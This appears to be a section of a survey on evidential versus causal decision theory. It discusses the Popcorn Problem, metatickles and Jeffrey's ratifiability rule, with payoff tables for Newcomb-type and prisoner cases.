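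The theorem depends on the agent believing that the demon is infallible, as Seidenfeld's objection depended on an infallible predictor. Skyrms acknowledged that the theorem may not be decisive, since a defender could say that the special kind of rational agent they have in mind should not have such beliefs. The theorem is also compatible with Huttegger's result. In many versions of his model, deliberation that starts from probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 never moves away from them, so two-boxing is guaranteed only for agents who think that the predictor might be wrong.

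### The Popcorn Problem

In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel used another example, which does not require an infallible predictor, to argue that Eells's defense fails even if deliberation always removes the correlation.

A woman in a movie theater wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She is also nearly sure that when there is popcorn, and only then, the theater flashes the word "POPCORN!!!" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice consciously. She considers herself highly suggestible and expects to go for popcorn only if the signal influences her. Going would therefore be a strong sign that there is popcorn, and staying in her seat a strong sign that there is none.

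Sobel ranks the outcomes from very good to very bad without giving numbers. The following values fit the ranking:

| | Popcorn available | Sold out |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −5 | 0 |

Suppose she gives herself a 1% chance of going, and the probability of popcorn is 95% if she goes and 1% if she stays. The overall probability of popcorn is then about 2%. U is about −9.6 for going and −0.1 for staying, so causal decision theory sensibly favors staying. But V is 9 for going and slightly below 0 for staying.

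When she deliberates using V, she finds that going has the higher value and becomes more confident that she will go. Since going is a sign of popcorn, she also becomes more confident that there is popcorn. Suppose the correlation then disappears, as Eells says it should, and leaves her 95% sure of popcorn whatever she does. V is now 9 for going and −4.75 for staying, and U has the same values because act and state are independent. The two theories agree, but only because she changed her mind about the popcorn after noticing her own inclination to go.

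Two-boxing is dominant in Newcomb's problem, so it would not matter if deliberation had distorted the agent's opinion of what is in the box. But in the Popcorn Problem, the right act depends on whether there is popcorn, and a distorted opinion leads to the wrong choice. Sobel doubted that anyone would have tried the tickle defense if philosophers had noticed early on that the conflict between V and U does not require dominance.

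Eells replied in *The Popcorn Problem* (1989) that the case is not a counterexample to evidential decision theory or to his account of deliberation. A defender can question how the woman comes to expect popcorn. If the signal works by giving people a craving, she can check whether she has one. If she has no new craving and is inclined to go only because she calculated V, her inclination is not evidence that the theater flashed the signal, and she should go on believing that the popcorn has sold out. If the signal instead makes people go regardless of their beliefs and desires, the case violates Eells's premises.

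But Sobel also mentions a version without a signal, in which the manager is a reliable predictor who stocks popcorn only for customers he expects to buy it. Such a manager could foresee an inclination that comes from calculating V. The defender must then challenge the woman's initial belief that there is no popcorn. If she knows that she maximizes V and that the manager can predict this, she should have expected him to stock some. This reply resembles the one Skyrms anticipated for the Nice Demon, and it likewise limits the defense to agents whose initial beliefs already take their own decision rule into account.

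Eells's reply did not persuade Sobel. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, Sobel (1991) thought attention to metatickles would plausibly prevent conflicts between ideal agents of the two kinds, but argued that they would still act differently in some problems without a dominant act. He added that they would hope for different things in some cases where they have no choice to make, including cases about another person's actions. Those cases matter if a theory of rational choice should fit with a theory of what it is rational to want.

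## Jeffrey's rule: choose what you would still choose after deciding

Eells kept the rule of maximizing V and argued about which beliefs an agent would use in applying it, whereas Jeffrey changed the rule itself. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed that an agent should perform only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, performing it is at least as good as performing any alternative. Jeffrey also put the rule more romantically: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

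### Deciding and acting

The rule depends on a distinction between deciding on an act and performing it. People usually do what they decide to do, but a slip can prevent this. In a passage quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Jeffrey imagines a prisoner who decides to confess but has a stroke before he can speak, and another who decides to stay silent but confesses because he has been secretly drugged. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, because the rule concerns final decisions.

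Write V(B | decide A) for the evidential value of act B on the supposition that the agent has decided on A:

V(B | decide A) = P(S₁ | B & decide A) × D(B & S₁) + P(S₂ | B & decide A) × D(B & S₂)

Option A is ratifiable if V(A | decide A) is at least as high as V(B | decide A) for every alternative B. The formula works only if someone who decides on A could slip and do B instead. Otherwise, doing B after deciding on A would have probability zero, and V(B | decide A) would be undefined.

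In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision already tells her nearly everything that her act could tell her about the box. Jeffrey had made the same point about a pair of prisoners in 1981, in a passage that Huttegger quotes. A prisoner who knows his own decision knows almost as much about the other's choice as he will know after acting. If slips have nothing to do with the contents of the box, the probability of the million is 0.9 given a decision for one box and 0.1 given a decision for two, whatever the agent then does:

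| Supposed decision | V(one box) | V(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Two boxes | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Whether she supposes she has decided on one box or on both, taking both would be better by 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable choice.

These figures are the same as those given earlier for Eells's agent after she had recognized her state of mind. Unlike Eells's agent, Jeffrey's agent does not need to know which state of mind she is in. She only has to suppose each decision in turn, which she can do even if she understands her own motives poorly.

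Before the decision, V is 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking two, but under Jeffrey's rule the agent should still take two. The rule adds the notion of a decision to the theory without mentioning causes.

The rule also seems to distinguish symptoms from effects. In the dinner guest's case, the hosts may adapt the menu to the wine. If he decides on white but picks up a bottle of red by mistake, they will respond to the red, so the bottle is still evidence about the menu after he has decided. V remains 8 for white and 7 for red whichever decision he supposes he has made. Only white is therefore ratifiable, and the new rule agrees with the old one.

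### Van Fraassen's prisoners

The same 1983 edition reports a counterexample that Bas van Fraassen had suggested to Jeffrey. Two prisoners each choose whether to confess. They think so much alike that each regards her own choice as a strong sign of the other's, though neither can influence the other. The payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign:

| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
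| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing dominates silence. But if a prisoner is nearly certain that the other will make the same choice, V is about −4 for confessing and −1 for silence, so the old rule recommends silence.

If the prisoners' slips are unrelated, Jeffrey's rule corrects this. Van Fraassen supposed instead that whatever might make one prisoner slip would probably affect the other in the same way. If she decides to confess and then somehow stays silent, the other has probably done the same, and both get one year. These are the approximate values:

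| Supposed decision | Slips unrelated: confess | Slips unrelated: silent | Slips shared: confess | Slips shared: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | −10 | −4 | −1 |
| Stay silent | 0 | −1 | −4 | −1 |

Only confessing is ratifiable if the prisoners' slips are unrelated, but if the slips are shared, only silence is ratifiable, even though confessing still dominates. It doesn't matter how rare slips are, because the calculation is conditional on one occurring. The slips don't have to be perfectly correlated either. After a prisoner decides to confess, silence has the higher V as long as a slip into silence makes it more than two-thirds likely that the other prisoner is silent too.

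Jeffrey still thought confessing was right, and he gave up the rule as a general solution. In the book he says the rule works in "many (alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases. Sobel suspects that Jeffrey added the parenthesis just before the book went to press.

Sobel found the example far-fetched. A slip cannot be a change of mind, so it has to be something like a stroke, and a prisoner has little reason to think that she would have a stroke only if the other prisoner did. He accepted it as a counterexample because it is possible, but thought the Popcorn Problem was a more natural example. In that problem, going for popcorn is ratifiable, because once the woman had decided to go, only an unrelated accident would stop her. Staying is not ratifiable, because going after a firm decision to stay would suggest that the hidden signal had moved her.

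### Whether slips must be random

Armendt showed that van Fraassen's example also undermines Eells's defense. A prisoner's knowledge of her beliefs and desires may screen off the other prisoner's behavior from her own choice. But her slips do not come from her beliefs and desires, so no amount of self-knowledge will screen off the other's behavior from what she actually does.

The problem gets worse as she nears a decision. If she is 99.99% sure that she will choose to confess and thinks that one choice in a hundred goes wrong, slips account for about 99% of the probability she gives to staying silent.

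Armendt formulated a condition that would save the defense. The agent must think a slip from silence into confession is exactly as likely as a slip from confession into silence, whether or not the other prisoner confesses. Van Fraassen's prisoner doesn't meet this condition, because she expects that if the other prisoner is confessing, any slip of her own will be into confession.

Eells and Sober argued in 1986 that a rational agent should regard the direction of a slip as random. In their view, if she thinks something will make her act match the state however she deliberates, she should not think her problem calls for rational decision. They conceded that causal decision theory may give the right answer when such a force operates only some of the time, but held that it has an advantage over evidential decision theory only to the extent that standards of rational choice do not apply.

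Armendt replied that correlated slips can be too rare to make deliberation pointless. A prisoner whose choice takes effect 99 times in 100 still has good reason to choose carefully. Even if the standards of rational choice apply more fully to some problems than to others, evidential decision theory still fails in problems where they largely apply. He offers the analogy of an agent who believes that space aliens influence an unpredictable 1% of her choices. Decision theory is still useful to her in the other 99%, and she cannot tell before choosing which group a problem belongs to.

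This reply seems right. Eells and Sober's argument is strong only when the agent has almost no control over what she does, but van Fraassen's example works however much control she has.

### When no act is ratifiable

Jeffrey's rule can also fail to recommend anything. In a problem that Skyrms calls the Mean Demon, a demon predicts the agent's act and arranges the state to hurt her:

| | Demon predicted act 1 | Demon predicted act 2 |
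|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

Whether she decides on act 1 or act 2, she expects the demon to have predicted it, and the other act then looks better. Neither act is ratifiable. Skyrms suggests that an agent who sees this in advance may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act with the higher current U, even though she expects to regret it.

A worse difficulty arises when the only ratifiable act is foolish. Skyrms made this point in 1984, and Schwarz illustrates it in *Back to ratificationism?* An agent may open a black box, open a white box, or open neither and receive one cent. If a near-perfect predictor predicted black, the black box holds $2 and the white one $1,000,000. If the predictor predicted white, the white box holds $1 and the black one $1,000. If the predictor predicted neither, both are empty.

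Someone who decides to open the black box will wish she had chosen the white one, and vice versa. Someone who decides to open neither can be confident that the boxes are empty, so she is content with her cent. Opening neither box is therefore the only ratifiable act, even though opening either one would almost certainly bring at least a dollar.

Schwarz considers rescuing the rule by treating states of indecision as options. An agent could settle into being undecided between black and white, which would be ratifiable and better than the cent. He is not fully convinced, since someone could add to the example that the agent will be punished for indecision.

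### Ratifiability as a test for causal decision theory

Some philosophers wanted to use ratifiability to improve causal decision theory instead of replacing it. Eells and William Harper offered a case that seemed to call for this. An agent chooses among acts A, B and C, and an accurate predictor has forecast only whether she will choose C:

| | C predicted | C not predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
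| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. If she decides on A, the predictor has probably forecast that she will not choose C, and B would bring 3 instead of 1. If she decides on C, the predictor has probably foreseen it, and A would bring 5 instead of 4. If she decides on B, she has no reason to switch.

U depends on the probability she assigns, before choosing, to the predictor having forecast C. It is highest for B if that probability is below one-third, for C if it is between one-third and one-half, and for A if it is above one-half. At 0.6, for example, U is 3.4 for A, 2.4 for B and 3.2 for C. Eells and Harper held that B is the correct choice and that causal decision theory is mistaken whenever it recommends another act. Harper proposed adding a test for ratifiability, while Eells preferred adding metatickles.

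Armendt denies that anything needs fixing. If the agent thinks the predictor probably forecast C, she should choose A. It is nice when the best choice is also ratifiable, meaning that she would remain happy with it, but ratifiability does not make a choice correct. He agrees that an agent who learns something while deliberating should use it. Causal decision theory allows that, and he sees no reason to think that what she learns will always lead her to B.

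The payoffs support him on this last point. Suppose her probability for the forecast of C follows her probability of choosing C. At one-half, A and C are both worth 3 and B is worth 2.5. A looks better if she leans further toward C, and C looks better if she leans slightly away from it. She can therefore end up undecided between A and C without ever being drawn to B.

Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, went further and argued that such considerations give an agent no reason for or against an option. Three years earlier, he had thought they should carry some weight.

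The critics are persuasive about the example of the cent, where insisting on a ratifiable act is plainly costly. The three-act example is less clear. If an agent picks A because she thinks C was forecast, her choice gives her strong evidence that C was not forecast. Armendt can say that she chose well given the beliefs she had, but Eells and Harper can ask why she should act on beliefs that she expects her decision to overturn.

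### Whether the rule relies on causal notions

The attraction of Jeffrey's rule was that it did without causes. Skyrms doubted that it really could. He held that only one precise definition of ratifiability made sense in a framework containing both V and U. Let U(B given A) be the causal value of B, calculated with the probabilities that the states would have if the agent learned that she performs A. Then A is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative B:

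U(A given A) ≥ U(B given A)

The definition supposes the act rather than a decision to perform it, so slips between deciding and acting no longer matter. In van Fraassen's case, if we suppose confession, confessing is worth −4 and silence −10. If we suppose silence, confessing is worth 0 and silence −1. So only confessing is ratifiable, as Jeffrey wanted. In the Popcorn Problem, going and staying are now both ratifiable, so the rule no longer forbids the sensible act, but it doesn't select it either.

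Skyrms also proved a result in the rule's favor. Suppose the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously during deliberation. If the agent ends up certain of an act that has stayed ratifiable over the last stretch of deliberation, that act has the highest U at the moment of choice.

But the definition works only if the agent has already picked out states that her acts cannot influence, and this takes causal judgment. If the dinner guest treats the menu as a state, then given the choice of red, red is worth 7 and white is worth −4, so red counts as ratifiable along with white. To avoid this, he must recognize that the wine affects the menu. Once he has made such judgments, Skyrms observes, he can find the right act more simply by maximizing U. Skyrms saw the main value of ratifiability in its connection with game theory, where an equilibrium is a combination of choices from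 which no player has reason to depart.

A supporter of Jeffrey who keeps the original wording cannot simply disregard all correlations between slips and states, because some of them matter. If the guest brings red by mistake, he should expect the hosts to adapt to it, and the rule gives the right answer because it takes this into account. But if a prisoner stays silent by mistake, she should not treat the other's probable silence as a benefit of her own silence. The bottle influences the menu, while the prisoners' slips merely share a cause. It is hard to see how the rule could separate the two cases without referring to that difference.

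James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, reached a similar verdict in 2007. He found Jeffrey's reasons for abandoning ratifiability uncompelling, but thought that arguments from ratifiability, where they are valid, tacitly presuppose causal decision theory. *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs* (Shin 1991) derives a formal version of Jeffrey's idea from beliefs about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Under certain restrictions on those beliefs, evidential and causal decision theory coincide. This reconciles the two theories in a sense, but it relies on beliefs close to what Stalnaker had used to introduce the causal theory.

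### Jeffrey's later doubts about the problem

In papers of 1988 and 1993, Jeffrey recast ratifiability in terms of how an agent's probabilities change as she deliberates. *Decision* includes a model of this kind, in which the agent's choice and the prediction are separate draws from one urn. The urn holds tickets marked "1" or "2", for the number of boxes taken, in unknown proportions. Her draw is evidence about the predictor's draw only while she is unsure of the proportions. As she becomes convinced that nearly all the tickets are marked "2", the correlation fades, and two-boxing comes to have a higher V than one-boxing when she is about 99.9% sure that she will take both boxes. But the model does not explain why she should become more confident that she will two-box while one-boxing still has the higher V.

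*Decision* then questions whether Newcomb problems are decisions at all. In a real decision, Jeffrey argues, the agent's probabilities for her acts drive her probabilities for the states. As she becomes surer of an act, the probability of each state given that act stays fixed. This isn't true of the smoker who believes in Fisher's gene. Her probability of cancer given smoking starts at 9.3%, then moves toward 20% as she becomes surer that she has the gene, or toward 1% as she becomes surer that she doesn't. Her genes have already given her a 90% chance of smoking if she has the gene and a 50% chance if she doesn't. She is not making up her mind but "trying to discover how it is already made up".

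Jeffrey adds that Newcomb problems specify too much. Suppose that the million is 90% likely if the agent takes one box and 10% likely if she takes two, and also that she is 90% likely to take one box if the million is there. These figures fix her probability of taking one box at one-half before she begins to deliberate. In an ordinary decision problem, only the probabilities of the states given the acts are fixed, and her probability for each act is free to change. He compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of an endless staircase, in which each step looks sound but the whole could not exist. He concludes that once such problems are excluded, the V of each act stays constant throughout deliberation, and his 1965 rule of maximizing V is adequate.

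Joyce answered that this underestimates what an agent learns by deciding. Her beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it, so by deciding she creates evidence about her act that can outweigh any earlier correlation. Someone whose record suggests even odds of one-boxing can decide on two boxes and become nearly certain that she will take both, so she can see either act as open to her. Joyce concluded that Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

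His answer is convincing for the boxes, where, as Jeffrey admits, the agent can surely take one or both, but less convincing for the smoker. Jeffrey points out that people who have repeatedly "quit" know what it is like to keep resolving to stop and then relapsing, and for them a decision to stop is weak evidence that they will.
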